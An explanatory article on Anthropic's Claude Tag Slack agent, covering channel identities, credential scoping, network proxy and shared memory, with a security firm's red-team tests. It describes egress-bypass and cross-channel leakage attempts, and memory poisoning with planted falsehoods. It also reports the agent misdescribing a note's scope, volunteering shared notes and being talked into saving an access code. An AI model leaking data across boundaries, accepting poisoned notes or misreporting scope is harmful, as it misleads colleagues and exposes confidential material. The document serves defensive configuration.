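# Claude Tag in Slack: per-channel identities, admin controls and company data

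## Claude Tag, Slack channels and the accounts Claude uses

Claude Tag is an AI agent for workplaces that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs inside the messaging program Slack. An employee writes "@Claude" in a shared conversation, followed by a task, such as finding the cause of a software fault or listing what is still open before a product launch. Claude does the work and posts the result where everyone in the conversation can read it. It differs from an ordinary chatbot mainly in the accounts it uses. In a shared conversation, Claude works with its own logins, which the company's administrators create for it, so what it can open depends much more on which conversation a request comes from than on who makes it.

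Anthropic launched Claude Tag on 23 June 2026. *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), the company's launch post, describes it as a beta for Team and Enterprise customers that runs on one model, Opus 4.8, and replaces an older app named Claude in Slack. The post also says that an internal version of Claude Tag creates 65% of the product team's code. But in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*, Nolan (2026) reported that Cat Wu, Anthropic's head of product for Claude Code and Cowork, told her Claude Tag was approving and incorporating 65% of the code changes the team submitted. These accounts describe different tasks, and neither is much evidence of how the agent performs at other companies.

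More than five months later, Claude Tag is still in public beta, and Anthropic warns that features may change before general release. It is not available on individual plans (Free, Pro, Max and Ultra). Users are no longer limited to a single model. They can ask in a conversation for any Opus or Sonnet model available to their organization (Anthropic's example is Opus 5.5), and a footer under each reply names the model that wrote it. Whatever the user picks, Anthropic also uses two models in the background. A checker running on Claude Sonnet 5 reviews each action before Claude takes it in a channel, and Claude Opus 5 is used for checks on tasks that involve an employee's personal tools.

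### Slack, and an invented company

A Slack workspace is a group of members and their conversations. Most conversations happen in channels, whose names begin with #. Any regular member can find, read and join a public channel. Only people who have been added to a private channel can read or search its messages. Replies to a message can appear under it in a thread. Direct messages, or DMs, are conversations outside channels between two people or among a small group.

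Channels can also include people from outside the company. A guest, often a contractor, has an account in the company's workspace with access to only certain channels. A Slack Connect channel is shared by two or more companies, and people from each company use it from their own workspace.

Anthropic tells Slack administrators that Claude reads and posts only in direct messages and channels it has joined. Installing the app does not add Claude to any channel. A member can add it with the command "/invite @Claude", but only someone already in a private channel can add it there. By default, however, Claude can also search by keyword for messages in public channels it hasn't joined, as any Slack user can.

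The cases below all take place at Ferncastle, a fictional company with one Slack workspace, but the rules in them are Anthropic's. Ferncastle has two public channels, #general for all staff and #analytics for questions about sales and customer numbers. It also has two private channels, #legal and #platform-eng, which is for the engineers who keep the company's software running. Ines is an analyst, Tomas administers the Slack workspace, and Ruth manages the company's Anthropic account.

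### From a mention to a reply

A session is the unit of Claude's work, and a channel where Claude works at the top level, outside threads, has its own session. Suppose Ines writes in #analytics, "@Claude why did sign-ups fall last week?" The channel's session receives the message. It would reply directly to a small question, but this one needs investigation, so it starts a second session in a thread under her message. That thread keeps its session from then on.

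The thread's session runs in a sandbox, a temporary, isolated computer. By default, the sandbox is in the cloud, separate from Ines's laptop. Even if Ferncastle has connected no other tools, Anthropic lets every session read its own thread and the channel's history, search the workspace, and write and run code. That is enough for Claude to turn a spreadsheet someone posted into a chart. To query Ferncastle's data warehouse, the database that holds the sign-up numbers, Claude also needs a login. A network checkpoint called Agent Proxy adds the login's key to the outgoing request, so the sandbox never holds the key.

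While a longer task runs, Claude keeps a checklist in the thread and ticks items off by editing the message. Slack sends no notification for an edit, so the thread can look inactive while Claude is still working. Anyone in #analytics can change the task by replying in the thread, for example with "leave out the test accounts", without mentioning @Claude again. Anyone can also press a Stop button, after which Claude posts a line naming the person who pressed it. When the task is finished, Claude posts the answer in the thread as text, a document, a chart or, for programming work, usually a draft pull request, which is a proposed code change that an engineer can inspect before accepting.

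The sandbox is removed a few minutes after Claude finishes its turn. The thread stays in Slack, and Anthropic keeps a transcript of what Claude read and said in the session. If Ines comes back with another question, the session resumes from the transcript in a new sandbox. A second thread in #analytics would have its own session and sandbox. The two sessions would share nothing directly, but in both, Claude would read the notes it saves about the channel.

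Claude can start work without being mentioned. A channel member can ask for a routine, which is a task, such as a Monday summary of sign-ups, that Claude runs on a schedule or when something happens. A routine uses the channel's access, just as a typed request does, even if the person who set it up is away. Claude may also answer a message that isn't addressed to it if it judges that a reply is warranted.

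### Whose accounts Claude uses

In the earlier Claude in Slack, by contrast, each user linked a personal Claude account. Anthropic describes that app as answering as the user and using the user's connected tools. If Ines and an engineer had asked the same question in the same channel, the app could have drawn on different documents for each. Both Slack and Anthropic gave 3 August 2026 as the date of the changeover, and Anthropic has since retired the old version. The app and the @Claude handle stayed, but if users had linked code repositories and other tools to their own accounts, Claude could not use them in channels until an administrator connected them again.

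In Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, Noah Zweben of the Claude Code team gives two reasons for the change. Agents now keep working on tasks long after the person who asked has logged off. Also, when three engineers and a product manager are all directing the agent in one channel, no single person's permissions are right every time. Anthropic therefore gives Claude an agent identity, its own set of accounts for acting in a channel. Claude posts in Slack as the Claude app, proposes code as the Claude GitHub App, and queries a data warehouse through a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Ines doesn't need a Claude account to use any of this, and by default anyone in the workspace can tag Claude in a channel.

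Zweben describes a separate identity for each private channel and a shared one for all the public channels in a workspace. At Ferncastle, #legal and #platform-eng would each have their own identity, and #general and #analytics would share one. Administrators can now also give an individual public channel its own access, so the shared grouping is a default they can change.

One-to-one DMs still work as they did before. If Ines has linked her Claude account and messages Claude privately, Claude uses her own connected tools, the usage counts against her seat, and the work appears under her name, except that pull requests come from the Claude GitHub App. Group DMs work like channels, so Claude uses the access that an admin set for the workspace and the organization, and Anthropic bills the organization.

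The two arrangements have become less distinct since Zweben wrote. Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* describes how Claude can now use a member's own linked tools, such as a calendar or an email account, for tasks that member requests in a channel. The member has to allow this first, and the work runs with the member's permissions and under the member's name. That is a real safeguard, but it differs from the one Zweben described. He argued that a shared channel could never give others a way into someone's private documents because no personal credentials were involved, whereas that protection now depends on consent and checks.

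### Who holds the controls

Tomas runs Ferncastle's Slack, but he has only a small part in running Claude there. He installs the app and sends "@Claude connect" in a channel. Claude replies in a message only he can see, with a pairing code that works once and expires in 15 minutes. He gives the code to whoever is setting up Claude Tag. He doesn't need a Claude account, and installing the app doesn't give Claude access to Ferncastle's code, files or databases.

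Ruth does the rest because she is an Owner, the role that controls most Claude Tag settings in a company's Claude organization (its account with Anthropic, separate from its Slack workspace). She redeems the code on claude.ai, sets a monthly spending limit, chooses the first channels and switches Claude on. Then she can start connecting tools. Anthropic's setup guide recommends treating Claude much like a new hire: create an email address for it, invite that address to the tool, give the account the narrowest role that covers the work, and generate a key while signed in as Claude. Once Ruth saves the key, it becomes a connection, a credential that Claude can use in channels to access an outside service. Newer documentation uses the term "Claude Tag connector" for the same thing.

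Every setting of this kind applies to a scope, which can be all of Slack, one workspace or one channel. Narrower scopes inherit settings from broader ones. A channel's own connections and instructions add to what it inherits, while its own choice of model replaces the inherited one. Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?*, which announced the August changeover, listed private channels as the narrowest scope, but the current glossary includes any channel, public or private. To avoid setting up the same tools repeatedly, Ruth can group connections, allowed web hosts, code repositories and plugins (packages of instructions for a tool or a process) into an access bundle, a named set that she can attach to any number of scopes.

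According to the same article, only an Owner or Primary Owner could set up access and channels, and the organization's Admin role could not. Anthropic has since loosened this on the Enterprise plan, where an Owner can now delegate to a Claude Tag admin, who manages bundles and channel settings, or to a channel manager, who manages particular channels. Unless an admin blocks it, anyone in a channel who also belongs to the Claude organization can edit Claude's standing instructions there and add plugins. Spending limits are on a separate usage page, according to Anthropic's map of the settings.

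Ruth decides what Claude can reach from #legal, but the channel's membership is managed in Slack, and anyone in the channel can ask Claude questions there.

### What Anthropic promised at launch

The launch post told administrators to think of the setup as creating separate Claude identities for different uses. Everything, including memories, would stay within the channels they defined. A Claude set up for sales work would not pass memories to one set up for engineering, nor give engineers "access to any sales data or tools." Taken literally, the claim about engineers' access is too strong, because the separation is by channel and an engineer who is also a member of the sales channel can ask Claude there.

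Wu also told Nolan that people handling very sensitive data, such as personnel records, can DM Claude and be confident that nothing leaks. Zweben likewise recommends DMs for tools that should never be available in a channel.

The post said administrators could cap what Claude spends, both for the whole organization and for individual channels. According to Anthropic, adding Claude to Slack carries no per-person charge. Work in channels instead draws on a balance that an Owner funds and that everyone in the workspace can use by default, so spending caps matter more than they would with a subscription.

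The post also said that administrators "can view a log of everything that @Claude has done" and see who requested each task. This is the broadest of the launch promises, and it is already hard to reconcile with Anthropic's current documentation, which says admins have no page or export showing the individual messages people send to Claude.

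## Separate credentials for a legal channel and an engineering channel

Ferncastle's lawyers want Claude to search the contracts in the company's document store, and the engineers want it to work on code and query the data warehouse. Ruth has to connect the document store for #legal and the code and warehouse for #platform-eng, while keeping each team out of the other's tools. Claude starts with no access to any of these systems, so what it can use in each channel depends on where she adds access.

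Ruth first limits Claude's access in the tools themselves. According to Anthropic's *Give Claude access to your tools*, Claude can open whatever the connected account can open, and the connection has no setting to restrict it to certain folders or projects. For #legal, Ruth therefore creates an account for Claude in the document store and shares only the contract folders with it. For #platform-eng, she creates a read-only service account in the warehouse. Google's tools need particular care because one type of Google key gives access as any user in the company unless an administrator restricts it to Claude's own account.

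If Ruth adds the document store from the general list of connections, the credential works in every channel as soon as she saves it, because Anthropic turns on the first credential for a service across all of Slack. Anyone in #general could then ask Claude about the contracts. To avoid this, she can add the credential from #legal's own settings page, which appears once a member has added Claude to the channel, or put it in a bundle, which applies nowhere until she chooses a place for it. Each channel's page also has a table of everything Claude can use there and where it was added, so she can check that the document store is missing from the table for #platform-eng.

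### Which channels share an identity

According to Zweben's account for Anthropic, each private channel, such as #legal or #platform-eng, has its own identity, while public channels share one.

Even so, under the rules in Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access*, from November 2026, Ruth can attach a bundle that gives #analytics access to the warehouse without giving #general access. The two descriptions are consistent if public channels start from the shared identity and can each add access of their own. In its current glossary, Anthropic defines agent identity only as the service accounts Claude acts with, and doesn't say whether a public channel with its own bundle counts as a separate identity. For Ruth, the important question is which access each channel has. Tenable, a security company, likewise describes the scope as the trust boundary that admins can control.

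Attaching a bundle to #analytics restricts access only weakly, because anyone who joins the channel can use the bundle's credentials through Claude. Anthropic therefore advises admins to keep powerful credentials in private channels.

A separate identity in Slack also doesn't mean a separate account in every tool. Claude uses the same GitHub App in all of Ferncastle's channels, and only the list of repositories differs. For other tools, Ruth chooses whether channels share an account. If she connected one document-store account to both #legal and #platform-eng, Claude could open the same folders from both channels, even if she had put the credential in two different bundles.

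### How access adds up

Besides the three scopes, a channel can get access through a channel rule, which applies a bundle to every channel whose name matches a pattern. Rules save work but are easy to misjudge. If Ruth attached the warehouse to every channel whose name begins with "platform-", anyone able to rename a public channel could change its name to #platform-lunch, and Claude would automatically join it with access to the warehouse.

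Narrower scopes add to wider ones, but how they do so depends on the type of access. Suppose Ferncastle also has an internal wiki, and Ruth has chosen the settings below. The table leaves out the document store and the warehouse, which she has attached only to particular channels.

| | Wiki credential | Repositories | Instructions |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Set for all of Slack | Read-only | handbook | Use British spelling |
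| Set for the workspace | None | website | Link to sources |
| Set for #platform-eng | Read and write | app, deploy-tools | Name the on-call engineer |
| Result in #platform-eng | Read and write | All four | All three, in this order |
| Result in #legal | Read-only | handbook, website | The top two |

When more than one credential covers the same address, Claude uses the one with the narrowest scope. In #platform-eng, two credentials cover the wiki's address, and Claude uses only the channel's own. If that credential expires and the wiki rejects it, Claude doesn't retry with the broader, read-only one, so the engineers would be unable to read the wiki through Claude, while the lawyers still could.

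The rule also lets an admin restrict a channel. If the Slack-wide credential can edit the wiki, Ruth can give #legal a read-only one, and Claude won't fall back on the Slack-wide credential when the wiki rejects an edit from #legal. The rule doesn't determine which credential Claude uses when two cover the same address at the same scope. Admins can't set their order, and Anthropic recommends avoiding such overlaps because nobody reviewing the setup could predict which one Claude would use.

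Claude reads all instructions, starting with the ones for all of Slack, so a channel instruction doesn't replace a wider one that it contradicts. Anthropic also warns that instructions are guidance and don't reliably block anything, so telling Claude in #platform-eng never to open contracts would be no substitute for withholding access to the document store.

Repositories and plugins granted to a channel add to those granted for all of Slack, so a broad Slack-wide grant is hard to contain. When Ruth grants code access, she can pick individual repositories or choose every repository in Ferncastle's GitHub account, including any the engineers create later. If she grants every repository for all of Slack, Claude can open the company's entire codebase from #legal. Attaching a bundle with one harmless repository to #legal changes nothing, since Claude already has access to every repository there.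 Removing a bundle from #legal takes away only what she had added to that channel.

Ruth can't give #legal a weaker GitHub credential, as she did for the wiki, because Claude's GitHub requests always act as the Claude GitHub App, even if an admin adds another GitHub token. She can either remove the grant from the top level and choose repositories for each place, or limit which repositories the app can access in GitHub itself. The GitHub limit would apply to every channel.

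Pluto Security, which sells security products for workplace AI, warned about this in July 2026 after seeing a connection set to all repositories. It also found that a Claude Tag setup dialog defaulted to the whole workspace, which was marked as recommended, and that the single-channel option was less obvious. An administrator in a hurry could therefore grant much more access than intended.

### A warehouse query, step by step

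When an engineer in #platform-eng writes, "@Claude how many sign-ups failed last night?", Claude starts work in a new sandbox. Deriv AI's *Inside Claude Tag for Slack* describes the sandbox as a temporary Linux virtual machine with a root shell, which gives Claude full administrative control of that machine. But the warehouse key isn't in the sandbox, so neither Claude nor the code it runs can print or copy it.

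Claude writes the query and sends it to the warehouse's web address. Agent Proxy carries only web traffic (HTTP and HTTPS), not the special protocols that many databases use. If Ferncastle's warehouse accepted only one of those protocols, Anthropic would have the company put a web interface in front of it. The warehouse also has to accept connections from the internet, because Anthropic doesn't support private network links.

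Agent Proxy then checks whether anything allows the request. Any one of three settings is enough.

| What covers the address | What Agent Proxy does |
| :- | :- |
| The allowed websites of a credential that applies in the channel | Adds the credential and forwards the request |
| A domain entry, meaning an address an admin has allowed without a login | Forwards the request without a credential |
| The network setting of the environment, the computing setup for the channel's sessions | Forwards the request without a credential |
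| None of these | Blocks the request |

In #platform-eng, the warehouse credential covers the address, so Agent Proxy takes the key from a separate store, adds it to the request and forwards it. Anthropic says the proxy retrieves the key only at that moment. After Ruth saves a key, the settings pages never display it again, and Agent Proxy sends it only to the addresses she listed. She may also be able to restrict it to certain paths or to read requests. Those restrictions would limit the operations Claude can call, but the records the warehouse returns would still depend on the service account's permissions.

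The warehouse receives a request from Ferncastle's service account and applies that account's permissions. The request comes from a range of internet addresses that Anthropic also uses for other services. Ferncastle can set its firewall to accept that range, but the rule will also admit Anthropic traffic unrelated to Claude Tag. The warehouse identifies the request as Ferncastle's by the login. The result returns to the sandbox, and Claude posts the answer in the thread.

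Suppose a lawyer asks the same question in #legal. Claude could write the same request, but the warehouse credential doesn't apply there. Agent Proxy blocks the request unless a domain entry or the environment allows the address, and Claude names the blocked address in the thread. If either setting allows the address, the request reaches the warehouse without a login, and the warehouse should reject it.

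Claude also won't post information from one channel in the other. It doesn't post anywhere else from a private channel, and requests made elsewhere can't get it to post into one. People can still share information themselves. If Claude publishes a web page from #legal, anyone in #legal can open it, and members with a Ferncastle Claude account can share it with colleagues or, by default, the whole organization. Separate credentials also don't keep everything Claude has learned separate, because it reads the notes it saves for the whole workspace in private channels too.

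Before Ruth configures the network, a sandbox can already reach a published list of sites from which programmers download software. This default level is now called Limited access. She can choose a stricter environment for #legal. An admin can also allow every address by entering a single asterisk. In July, according to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*, Anthropic had to enable this option for an organization first. By October, Anthropic's instructions were simply to type the asterisk into the form. An asterisk entry never carries a credential and at first allows only read requests. But a read request can still carry data out in the requested address, so an asterisk would be a poor choice for a channel full of contracts.

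Companies can now also run sandboxes on their own machines. Claude can't use admin-added connections in these sandboxes, and Anthropic warns that sessions sharing a container or disk can read and change each other's local copies of transcripts and memory. Ferncastle would have to give each session its own container to keep #legal and #platform-eng separate.

### GitHub and web search

In July, Anthropic's *How agent identity works* used a GitHub request as an example of traffic that crosses Agent Proxy. Anthropic now sends these requests through a separate GitHub proxy when it hosts the sandbox. This proxy also keeps the login outside the sandbox, but the three settings in the table above don't apply to it. Instead, it limits access to the repositories that Ruth has granted to the channel. If she has granted none of Ferncastle's private code to #legal, the GitHub proxy blocks requests for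 it. Claude may still be able to copy public repositories, which need no login.

A repository grant now lets Claude do more than it could in the summer with GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs such as tests and software releases. According to Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access*, from July, Claude could not start a job on demand, delete its logs or turn it off. Anthropic's reason was that starting a job runs new code with the repository's stored secrets, "so it needs a person." Claude can now do all three, although it still can't use one way of starting jobs. It also can't approve a job or a release that GitHub is holding for a person to check, and no admin setting can reduce its permissions. Pluto Security's July praise for a hard block on these actions is therefore out of date.

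Ferncastle's review rules may also let an engineer merge Claude's changes without a second person's review. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but Claude is the author of the ones it opens. If a branch requires only one approval, the engineer who asked Claude for a change can approve and merge it alone. Anthropic suggests requiring two approvals or adding a check that applies only to Claude's pull requests.

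When Claude copies a granted repository into the sandbox, it loads some of the instructions stored there, but never the file where programmers can list outside tools for Claude to connect to. An engineer can therefore influence how Claude works by editing a repository, but can't use that file to connect Claude to the document store in #platform-eng.

Claude can search the web from #legal even if Ruth has allowed no websites there, because the search runs on Anthropic's servers and not in the sandbox. Opening a page sends a request from the sandbox, so Agent Proxy checks it. A lawyer might therefore see Claude quote a court's website from the search results and then report that it can't open the link. In July, Anthropic told admins that no setting turns off web search in channels. It also said that searching opens no new path out of the sandbox, since the search request goes to Anthropic with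 the rest of the session's traffic.

### Taking access away

Suppose Ruth discovers that the warehouse account can read salary data, and she wants Claude to stop using the account immediately. How quickly Claude stops depends on what she changes.

If she edits the credential, Agent Proxy applies the change within about a minute, even in running threads. Removing the bundle from #platform-eng takes effect immediately, but running threads keep the plugins and instructions they started with. Conversations outside threads pick up the change at the next message in the channel. Deleting the bundle revokes its credentials everywhere it applied. In July, Anthropic warned that a running session might keep a revoked credential for a short time.

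Anthropic's guidance that month was inconsistent. *How Claude Tag works* said a thread kept its connections "for its whole life", and an admin's change would never affect it. Pluto Security gave similar advice. Anthropic's later instructions on editing credentials contradict that rule, but they don't give an exact cutoff for every kind of removal. Ruth's safest option is to disable the service account in the warehouse, which doesn't depend on how quickly Anthropic's systems update. Because the account belongs only to Claude, no employee loses access. Disabling it doesn't remove Claude's notes or transcripts.

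### Pluto Security's tests

Nearly all of these rules come from Anthropic, so Pluto Security's experiments are a useful outside check. In July 2026, the company tested Claude Tag in a live Slack workspace that it controlled, using harmless marker text and its own repositories and web addresses, and compared Claude's behavior with Anthropic's documentation. By its own account, it tried only a small set of attacks, and the model may not respond the same way every time. Pluto also sells security products, so it benefits from its conclusion that customers must secure their own configuration. Its results still favored Anthropic on the two boundaries that matter most here.

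Pluto Security tested whether Claude would reveal a private channel's contents in another channel. When a non-member asked for a summary, Claude replied that it couldn't find the channel. It also refused a member who asked from outside the channel, whether the member asked it to read the history, search the workspace or recall its notes, and even when the member supplied the channel's internal ID. Inside the private channel, Claude read the messages normally. At Ferncastle, a lawyer who asks Claude in #general should therefore get nothing from #legal, despite being a member of it.

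Pluto Security doesn't say how many times it repeated these requests. The requests also concern Slack messages, and the company doesn't describe trying to use one private channel's credential from another channel, which is the failure Ruth most needs to rule out. Anthropic says a request can't carry a credential from outside its channel. Ruth can test this herself by asking Claude in #legal for warehouse data.

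Anthropic now lets direct messages from people without a linked Claude account use bundles, so Pluto Security's conclusion that nobody could reach a channel's credentials that way no longer holds in general. Pluto Security based it on a test in which Claude refused to work in a direct message until the tester linked an account. A bundle attached only to #legal still doesn't apply in direct messages, which is another reason to keep the contracts out of the wider scopes.

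The network tests are stronger evidence, because they include a record from Anthropic's system as well as Claude's replies. On 8 July, Pluto Security asked Claude to contact a website that no setting allowed. Agent Proxy refused the connection, and Anthropic's network log for Pluto Security's own test organization showed one matching entry. It gave the address, the decision to deny, and the Slack user, channel and thread behind the request. The record for the same hour also showed a block on an unrelated address for a different user. (The log leaves out some other kinds of traffic, including GitHub requests.)

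Pluto Security then checked whether web browsing could get around the block. It asked Claude to summarize an ordinary-looking page on a site the company controlled. Claude tried, but the proxy stopped the request before any of the page loaded, and a unique marker on the page never appeared in the reply. Slack visits posted links to make previews, so Pluto Security filtered out those visits before concluding that Claude had not reached the site. In a separate attempt with a disguised address, Claude refused to make the request.

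Pluto Security also concluded that web search can't be used to send data out, because a search only returns results. However, the experiments it describes tested opening pages, not whether someone could hide confidential text in the search terms.

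## A fact learned in one channel and asked for in another

In #analytics, Ines and her colleagues agree to count a sign-up only once the customer has confirmed an email address, and she asks Claude to remember the definition. In #legal, the lawyers decide not to renew a supplier's contract, and one of them asks Claude to remember that. A week later, a colleague who belongs to neither channel asks Claude about both decisions in #general. Claude can repeat its own notes without a login, so its answers depend partly on which notes it reads in #general.

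Claude's memory is a set of short written notes. Members can tell Claude to save something, and Claude also saves facts on its own, such as a decision made in the channel. Anthropic organizes channel memory by place, not by person, and divides it into channel notes, which cover one channel's habits, responsibilities and decisions, and workspace notes, which cover what applies throughout the workspace, such as a company-wide convention.

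| Where someone asks | Notes Claude reads | Notes Claude can add to |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A public channel, such as #analytics or #general | That channel's own notes and the workspace notes | Both |
| A private channel, such as #legal or #platform-eng | That channel's own notes and the workspace notes | Only that channel's own notes |

Claude keeps separate notes for each one-to-one DM. In a channel, it can also read the transcripts of earlier sessions there. It can't search the text of those transcripts, so the person asking has to name a period or a topic.

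### The decision from #analytics

In #general, Claude will read the sign-up definition if it saved it as a workspace note, but not if it saved it as a channel note. Ines left the choice to Claude, and a definition that other teams might also use could reasonably go in either place. She could have written "remember for this channel", the wording in Anthropic's example.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group. While helping one scientist with crystallography experiments, the agent writes that scientist's methods into shared notes. Another scientist later asks what the group is doing, and the agent's summary reveals the first one's unpublished work. According to the paper, the agent saves whatever helps it do its job and has no way to tell which parts are safe to share. Claude faces a similar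 choice about what to save to workspace notes in #analytics, but not in #legal, where it can't save them.

Even if the definition were kept as a channel note, it wouldn't be secret, because Ines and her colleagues discussed it in a public channel, where Claude can look.

### Searching other channels

Anthropic says that when someone asks a question in #general, Claude can read other public channels it belongs to. It can search public channels it hasn't joined by keyword, but it can't read their full history. A search for "sign-up" could turn up Ines's message, and Claude could answer from that without using any notes.

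Ruth can narrow these searches with the "Channels Claude can search" setting, which is available only to Owners. By default, Claude can search all public channels, but she can limit it to the channels it is in. Claude could then still find the sign-up definition, because it is already in #analytics, but not messages in a public channel it hadn't been added to, such as one about an office move. Anthropic suggests that most organizations keep the default, since a narrower search can miss context that people expect Claude to have.

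Which setting applies depends on where someone asks, not on where the message is. A channel's value overrides the workspace's, which overrides the Slack-wide value, and an override can widen or narrow the search. If Ruth restricted the workspace but set #general to all public channels, anyone asking in #general could still get Claude to find messages about the office move. She can't turn workspace search off completely. Neither option searches private channels, so analysts who wanted to keep a discussion from the rest of Ferncastle would need to hold it in a private channel.

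### Posting in another channel

Ines can also share the decision by asking Claude to "post a summary of this thread in #general". Claude then posts a new message there, with a line underneath that links to her thread and names whoever last addressed Claude in it. That could be a colleague who replied after Ines made the request. Replies to the message in #general don't reach the session in #analytics, so anyone who wants Claude to continue the original task has to go back to the original thread.

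Claude can post this way only in public channels of the same workspace, never in a Slack Connect channel. It must already belong to the target channel, or someone has to invite it from there. When the request comes from a DM, the person must first approve the post. Their approval adds Claude to the target channel if necessary, and the line under the message names them as the approver.

### The decision from #legal

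In #legal, Claude can save the supplier decision only in that channel's notes. It doesn't read those notes in #general, workspace search doesn't cover #legal, and Claude won't post from #legal anywhere else. The colleague in #general should therefore learn nothing about the supplier from Claude. But if a lawyer mentions the decision in #general, or describes it to Claude in a DM and approves a post, it becomes a public message that Claude can find.

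Information moves much more easily in the other direction. In #legal, Claude reads the workspace notes and can search public channels, so the lawyers may well get the sign-up definition if they ask for it. A private channel's notes stay in that channel, but Claude can still use notes from public channels there.

Anthropic says an Owner can open, edit and delete the memory files of the workspace and its channels in the admin settings. This requires the Owner role but not channel membership, so Ruth, as an Owner, could read about the supplier without belonging to #legal.

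Within a channel, any member can ask Claude what it remembers and tell it to correct or forget an entry, even one a colleague asked it to save. The lawyers can't correct workspace notes from #legal, because everything Claude saves there goes into #legal's own notes. A lawyer who spotted a mistake in a workspace note would have to get it corrected from a public channel or ask Ruth.

### How the rules changed after July

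In the summer, Claude automatically shared memory from public channels across the workspace, according to Anthropic's July document *What Claude Tag remembers*. Claude could save an entry as one channel's notes, but those notes were still part of the workspace's shared memory, so a decision recorded in #analytics was available in #general even if nobody had chosen to share it. Public channels now have notes that stay in the channel, as private channels already did.

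| | Summer 2026 | December 2026 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude saves a fact in #analytics | It can use the fact in every channel | It can use the fact from memory elsewhere only if it saved a workspace note |
| Claude saves a fact in #legal | The fact stays in #legal's notes | The same |
| #legal becomes public | Claude stops reading the notes from the private period | Claude keeps reading those notes and adding to them |
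| #analytics becomes private | New notes stay in the channel, but earlier shared notes remain shared | Channel notes stay in the channel, and workspace notes remain shared |
| Who can view memory files in the settings | Admins and Owners | Owners |

The new rule for a private channel that becomes public is riskier than the old one. In July, opening #legal to the whole company would have left its old notes unread. Now anyone who joined could ask Claude what it remembers and hear about the supplier. Pluto Security's July hardening guide told companies not to make a private channel public to reset its memory, because the notes wouldn't move with it. The advice is still good, but now because the notes do move. Before opening #legal, the lawyers should ask Claude to list its notes and remove any that the rest of Ferncastle shouldn't see.

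Even if #analytics becomes private, any workspace notes Claude saved while it was public remain available throughout Ferncastle until someone removes them. Anthropic tells members to ask an Owner to do that. Deleting the channel in Slack wouldn't remove the notes either, because they aren't tied to the channel they came from, as Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion* explained in August.

### Pluto Security's memory tests

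Pluto Security tested Claude's memory in July, under the older rules, again using harmless marker text. It had Claude save a fact in one public channel. A user who had never belonged to that channel then asked about it in another public channel. Claude repeated the fact word for word and linked to the original message. When Pluto Security saved the same fact from a private channel, it didn't appear in a public one.

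The result for the private channel should still hold because that rule hasn't changed, but the result for public channels may not. If Claude saved the fact as a channel note today, memory alone shouldn't make it available in another channel. A tester might still see the same answer, because Claude could search for the original message. Pluto Security attributes the July result to memory but doesn't explain how it ruled out a search, which could also have supplied the link.

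Pluto Security also noticed that Claude described the saved note as available to future threads "in this channel", although people could get it from Claude anywhere in the workspace. Under the newer rules, that description would be correct for a channel note but still misleading for a workspace note.

Later, the testers asked an open-ended question that didn't mention the fact. Claude brought it up anyway and revealed that colleagues had recently asked about it too. The newer rules limit which notes Claude can read in a given channel, but they don't stop it from volunteering what those notes contain.

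In the last test, a tester asked Claude to save what looked like an access code. Claude refused and warned that the team's memory is shared, but agreed after the tester described the value as not sensitive. Because the refusal depended on what the tester told Claude, and other models may judge such a request differently, Ferncastle shouldn't count on such refusals to keep passwords out of the notes.

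### False and outdated notes

Because Claude volunteered the fact, Pluto Security concludes that someone could plant a plausible falsehood and have Claude repeat it to colleagues as established fact. The company planted only a harmless marker, so this is an extrapolation, but it is reasonable because anyone in a channel can have Claude save a note and Anthropic describes no approval step. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, describes the same weakness in other systems that share memory. Corrupted entries can spread faster than checks on individual agents can contain them, because each agent treats the shared store as reliable. The survey argues that saving something to shared memory should never silently widen its scope.

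By that standard, the separate notes for public channels are an improvement. A false channel note in #analytics misleads only the people who ask there, while a false workspace note reaches every channel, including #legal. Suppose someone in #general gets Claude to save a workspace note saying that small contracts no longer need legal review. The lawyers would recognize the mistake if Claude repeated it, but a new analyst probably wouldn't.

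Notes can now affect when Claude speaks as well as what it says. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* announced in August that Claude uses its memory and the channel's context and standing instructions to decide when to join a conversation without being asked. A wrong note about who handles contract questions could lead Claude to interrupt with bad advice or stay out of a conversation where it could have helped.

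Notes can also be wrong by accident. Deriv AI found that Claude had written a note unprompted during testing, recording what it had learned about its network restrictions and what it wasn't allowed to probe. Such a note could contain Claude's own misunderstanding. Notes also go out of date, which is probably a more common problem than sabotage. Anthropic warns that an entry from a few weeks ago may name a code repository or person in charge that has since changed. It advises keeping entries short, because long ones crowd out the rest, and suggests having Claude review its notes weekly and drop those that no longer apply.

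That routine relies on Claude to recognize its own mistakes, so it could miss a plausible falsehood. Ruth can also read the memory files herself, which Pluto Security recommends doing periodically. The workspace notes are the best place to start, since an error there can spread furthest.

### The sales and engineering example

At launch, Anthropic promised that a Claude set up for sales wouldn't pass memories to one set up for engineering. Whether that is true depends mainly on whether the sales channel is private or public. If it is private, the promise is consistent with both the July rules and the current ones. The July rules contradicted the promise for a public sales channel, because Claude automatically shared memory from public channels. Under the current rules, the promise holds for a public sales channel's own notes, but engineers can still get its workspace notes through Claude,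 even in a private engineering channel.

The claim that engineers would get no access to sales data has a similar weakness, because restricting a credential to one channel doesn't restrict who can read the results. Suppose Claude looks up a customer's renewal price in a public sales channel, using a credential that works only there. An engineer can't run the same lookup from #platform-eng, but Claude's answer is now a message in a public thread, and a search from #platform-eng can find it.

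News reports repeated the promise without this condition. In Fortune (2026), Nolan wrote that a Claude used by the HR team wouldn't pass information to the engineering team, or vice versa, but this is true only if both teams use private channels. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* said that a Claude for legal work can't put memories into the engineering channel. That is correct for a private channel like #legal.

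ITPro's *Meet Claude Tag, Anthropic’s new AI teammate that works in Slack* made a more serious mistake, reporting that Claude doesn't learn from conversations in private channels. Anthropic wrote in its launch post, in parentheses after a sentence about learning from other channels, "It doesn't report from private channels". Claude does learn in private channels. Under Anthropic's rules, each one has its own notes, and soon after the launch Deriv AI found a private channel's notes stored separately from the workspace notes, which Claude could read but not change from that channel. A lawyer who believed ITPro might discuss the supplier in #legal, expecting Claude to remember nothing. But Claude could save the decision without being asked and repeat it to anyone the lawyers later add to the channel.

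## A channel member who asks for data they cannot open themselves

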